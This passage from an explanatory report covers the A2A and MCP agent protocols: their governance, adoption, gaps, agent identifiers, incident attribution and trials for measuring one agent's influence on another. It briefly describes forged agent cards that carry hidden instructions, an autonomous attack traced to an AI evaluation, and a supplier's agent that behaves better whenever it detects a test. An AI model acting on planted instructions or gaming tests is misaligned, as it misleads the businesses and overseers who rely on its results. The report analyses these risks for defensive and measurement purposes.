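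4. Sending the task: The shop's agent sends a message with the delivery addresses and a request to avoid toll roads.
5. Waiting: The server can answer a simple question directly. For longer work it creates a task with its own identifier and a state, such as "submitted" or "working". If the depot's address is missing, the task pauses until the shop's agent supplies it. A task can also pause for authorisation, such as a person's approval.
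6. Receiving the result: The route arrives as a data file or a map, and the task's state changes to "completed". A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected.

The shop's agent receives no information about how the route planner works. As Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, the client gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. In Bellman and colleagues' terms, the two agents interoperate but are not integrated.

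The published guidance isn't always consistent. In its description of sending a message, the specification requires an immediate reply, but according to Ghumare, the call by default waits until the task ends or pauses, which is often why calls time out. Developers who rely on different descriptions could build agents that wait for different lengths of time.

### How the Model Context Protocol differs

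The route planner might use MCP to look up road closures in a traffic database. Its request would name the tool and the road, and the database's server would return the closures. An A2A client hands over a job and lets the other agent decide how to do it, whereas an MCP client calls a particular tool with particular inputs.

The July 2026 version of MCP made each request self-contained. Previously, a client had to open a session and keep returning to the same server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Now every request includes the protocol version and the client's details, so any of the provider's servers can handle it. For example, if a tool needs confirmation before deleting three files, the server returns the question and the information needed to continue. The client then repeats the request with the answer.

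The two protocols overlap, since a tool may rely on another agent. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an advertising industry body's reference agents for buying and selling mainly use MCP and keep A2A for conversational queries. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and messaging between agents among the MCP maintainers' priorities.

### Governance and use in 2026

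Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. By November, the stable version was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

This partly answers the earlier objection that owners who see no reason to cooperate will never agree on common middleware. Large companies have agreed on a format for agents in general, without needing to identify first which agents affect each other. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it in their cloud services, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

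Despite this support, A2A still has low usage, and the most advanced work with several agents happens on a single machine, according to the developer Dougherty (2026) in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* reports that APIs.io, a catalogue of software interfaces, found agent cards from 421 providers, but only 258 of them conformed to version 1.0.

MCP is much more widely used. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits. This overstates the number of users, since automated systems download the same software repeatedly. A better sign of growth is that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August as in January (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*, 2026).

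If agents mostly connect to tools and rarely to other companies' agents, much of the influence between companies' agents probably passes through shared tools, data and markets, and a record of A2A messages would not show it.

### What the protocols leave out

The protocols supply three parts of self-integration: discovery, description and messages. Discovery is limited because an agent must already have the other company's web address or a catalogue that lists it. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry. A2A also has no shared definitions of skills. Each skill has a name, a description, tags and examples, and a language model or a programmer has to decide from these whether "route optimisation" includes choosing the order of deliveries.

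A card may also be false. An attacker can copy a trusted company's card and change only the address, so that the shop's agent sends its customers' details to the attacker. The description on a card can contain hidden instructions to the agent that reads it. Cards can be signed, but signing is optional. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the key's owner signed it, but it doesn't show that the owner is trustworthy or that the description is true. The mapping company could promise live traffic data on a signed card and then use last month's. The shop could test the promise by requesting a route along a road it knows is closed, but the protocol doesn't include such a test.

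Checking an answer can be hard even when all the agents belong to one company. The cloud data company Eon used A2A to connect three specialist agents to its assistant. Eon reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Eon would still choose A2A.

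The protocols do help to trace direct influences. MCP now has standard labels that let engineers follow a request from an application through a tool's server to any further services. The trace shows which systems took part but not whether they changed the outcome, and it can't reveal an influence that involves no request. If the route planner sends many shops' vans down the same street, each shop's trace will look normal even though all the vans are late.

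A2A also leaves conflicts to the agents and their owners. An agent can refuse a task, ask for more information or try to cancel. But if two shops want the last delivery slot, A2A has no rule for deciding who gets it or whether one should compensate the other.

### Identifying agents and tracing incidents

A company harmed by an agent first needs to find out whose agent it was. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes giving each running instance of an agent a unique identifier, called an agent ID. Two copies of the same shopping agent working for different customers would have different IDs. An ID could also link to certifications or to a document describing the underlying AI system.

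Agent IDs could make incident reports more useful. An online shop that receives 10,000 fake orders could report which instance placed them, and the operator could stop that instance without shutting down every customer's agent. Chan and colleagues point out that internet addresses may not identify a particular instance. Login tokens can help, but only with services that require a login.

Attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and users. Careful operators are also more likely to adopt IDs than careless ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that services that deal only with agents could require an ID before any interaction, which would put some pressure on operators who prefer to stay anonymous.

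Engineers have since built parts of this. An A2A card can identify the company that provides an agent, and a task identifier marks one piece of work, but neither is a general ID for a running instance. The Linux Foundation has taken in the Agent Name Service, a project for verifying agents' identities and helping others find them. These tools work best with agents that connect through the intended channels, because an agent that breaks into a computer has no reason to identify itself.

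A 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows the difficulty of tracing an agent to its operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. The companies discovered that this evaluation was the source of the attack only when their investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene.

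The paper calls for a protocol that would let a victim turn what it observed into a request to the responsible AI vendor, which would then match the request to the run that caused the harm. Agents would not have to reveal their operators all the time, which would protect ordinary users' privacy. But the victim would still have to find the right vendor, and if the attacker runs an open model on private machines, there may be no vendor with records to search.

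Attribution is also narrower than influence detection, because it starts from a harmful event that someone has already noticed and identifies who was behind it. If a supplier changes its own agent's instructions and a purchasing agent gets slightly worse deals as a result, there is no such event to investigate.

### Why the cameras' method is hard to apply

Rudolph's method looks for a relation between a neighbour's settings and a system's own reward. With AI agents, both are hard to obtain.

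An agent's settings include its model, tools and instructions, which are mostly text, and companies often keep them secret. The agent card shows a version number, but a company could rewrite the instructions without changing the number. A new version also usually reaches every customer at once, so if the shop's deliveries get worse that week, the cause could be the new version or the holiday traffic.

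Publishing the instructions would not solve the problem. Almost every version of a long text is unique, so counting how often each version coincides with success would fail, as it does with exact camera angles. Someone would have to sort the texts into a few groups, such as instructions to answer at once and instructions to ask questions first, and those groups might leave out the difference that matters.

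The reward is no easier to measure. The share of A2A tasks that end as "completed" is an unreliable measure because the other agent reports that state itself, and it can mark a route as completed even if the route sends a van down a closed road. The shop should measure what it cares about, such as on-time deliveries, though it may have to wait days for the result. Where success is a matter of judgement, as with a research summary, the graders will make mistakes.

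Unlike a camera, an agent may also behave differently when it recognises that another system is testing its influence. For example, a supplier's agent could offer better terms whenever an order looks like a test, because its owner told it to or because it learned that good test results bring more business.

### An invented trial with a supplier's agent

An invented example shows what a trial would require. A retailer's agent orders goods from a supplier's agent, which has two modes. In quick mode it accepts an order at once, and in questioning mode it first asks for details. An order succeeds if the right goods arrive on time and within budget. The supplier picks the mode at random for each order, with equal probability. The retailer's agent succeeds 60% of the time when the supplier's agent is in quick mode and 40% of the time when it is in questioning mode.

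Half of all orders succeed, so the mutual information between the mode and success is:

0.6 × log₂(0.3 / 0.25) + 0.4 × log₂(0.2 / 0.25) ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 ≈ 0.03 bits

This is about a tenth of the value for the two robots and the box, so a system that ignored everything below 0.1 bits would miss this effect. Yet the quick mode would produce 600 successes in 1,000 orders and the questioning mode 400, a difference most retailers would consider worth acting on. The value in bits is small because it measures how well the mode predicts a single order, and much else affects whether an order succeeds.

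To detect the difference reliably, the retailer needs enough orders in each mode. A common choice is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

orders per mode = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

Using less rounded values and rounding the result up gives 95 orders per mode, or 190 in total. The trial produces about 19 fewer successes than using the quick mode throughout.

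The number rises quickly under less favourable conditions:

| Situation | Success rates the retailer would record | Orders needed per mode |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 60% and 40% | 95 |
| One grade in five is wrong, at random | 56% and 44% | 269 |
| The supplier's agent recognises half the orders in the questioning mode as tests and switches to the quick one | 60% and 50% | 385 |
| The true difference is half as large | 55% and 45% | 389 |

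The random choice is essential, for the same reason as with the cold store and the grid. Suppose standard orders succeed 70% of the time and custom orders 30%, whatever the mode. If three quarters of the quick-mode orders are standard and three quarters of the other orders are custom, the retailer would again record success rates of 60% and 40%, even though the mode has no effect.

Even a random trial can give misleading results if the agents remember earlier orders. If the supplier's agent asks questions on Monday, the retailer's agent might learn to include more detail on Tuesday, when the supplier's agent is in the quick mode. The retailer could prevent this by clearing its agent's notes between orders, but then it would be testing an agent unlike the one it normally uses. Both companies would also need to keep their models unchanged. At five orders a day, the basic trial would take 38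 days, and either model's developer might release an update in that time.

### Who could run such a trial

Only the supplier can switch the modes, but it may never find out whether an order met the retailer's needs, which the retailer can judge. They could run the trial together, with the supplier keeping the list of modes private until the retailer has graded every order, so that knowing the mode can't influence the grades. A supplier that wants to keep its customers might agree to this, but one that profits from the worse mode would not.

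An online marketplace that hosts both agents could do the switching and measuring itself, if its contracts allowed this. But it would have its own interests. If it earned a commission on every sale, for example, it might count an order as a success even if the retailer paid too much.

The retailer's agent can also choose between the two modes at random if the supplier's card offers them as separate skills. Or it can split orders at random between two suppliers. This second test would show which supplier's agent gives better results but not why, which is enough for many purposes.

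Neither option can detect influence from an agent that the retailer never deals with. If a rival's purchasing agent buys up the stock each morning, only the rival, or someone with authority over it, can randomize when the agent buys.

### Measurements with language models

Researchers who control every agent can easily run such trials, and some of the pricing and bargaining experiments described earlier in effect measured influence. Fish and colleagues, for instance, tested a textual setting by rewriting an agent's notes, much as one would test a camera's angle.

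In Lee's markets, prices settled in 19 of 20 markets with four Claude sellers, but in three of 20 after two GPT-5 nano sellers replaced two of them. The mutual information between the replacement and whether prices settled is roughly 0.54 bits, compared with 0.31 bits for the robots and the box. But this measures the effect on the whole market, including the new sellers' own prices. Using the profits of the two remaining Claude sellers as the reward would measure the influence on those sellers.

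These experiments worked because the researchers could choose the models, restart the market and read every price. Companies that connect through A2A exchange only the messages and results of their own tasks, so even a passive method like that of Venkatesh and colleagues would need a separate agreement to share more records.
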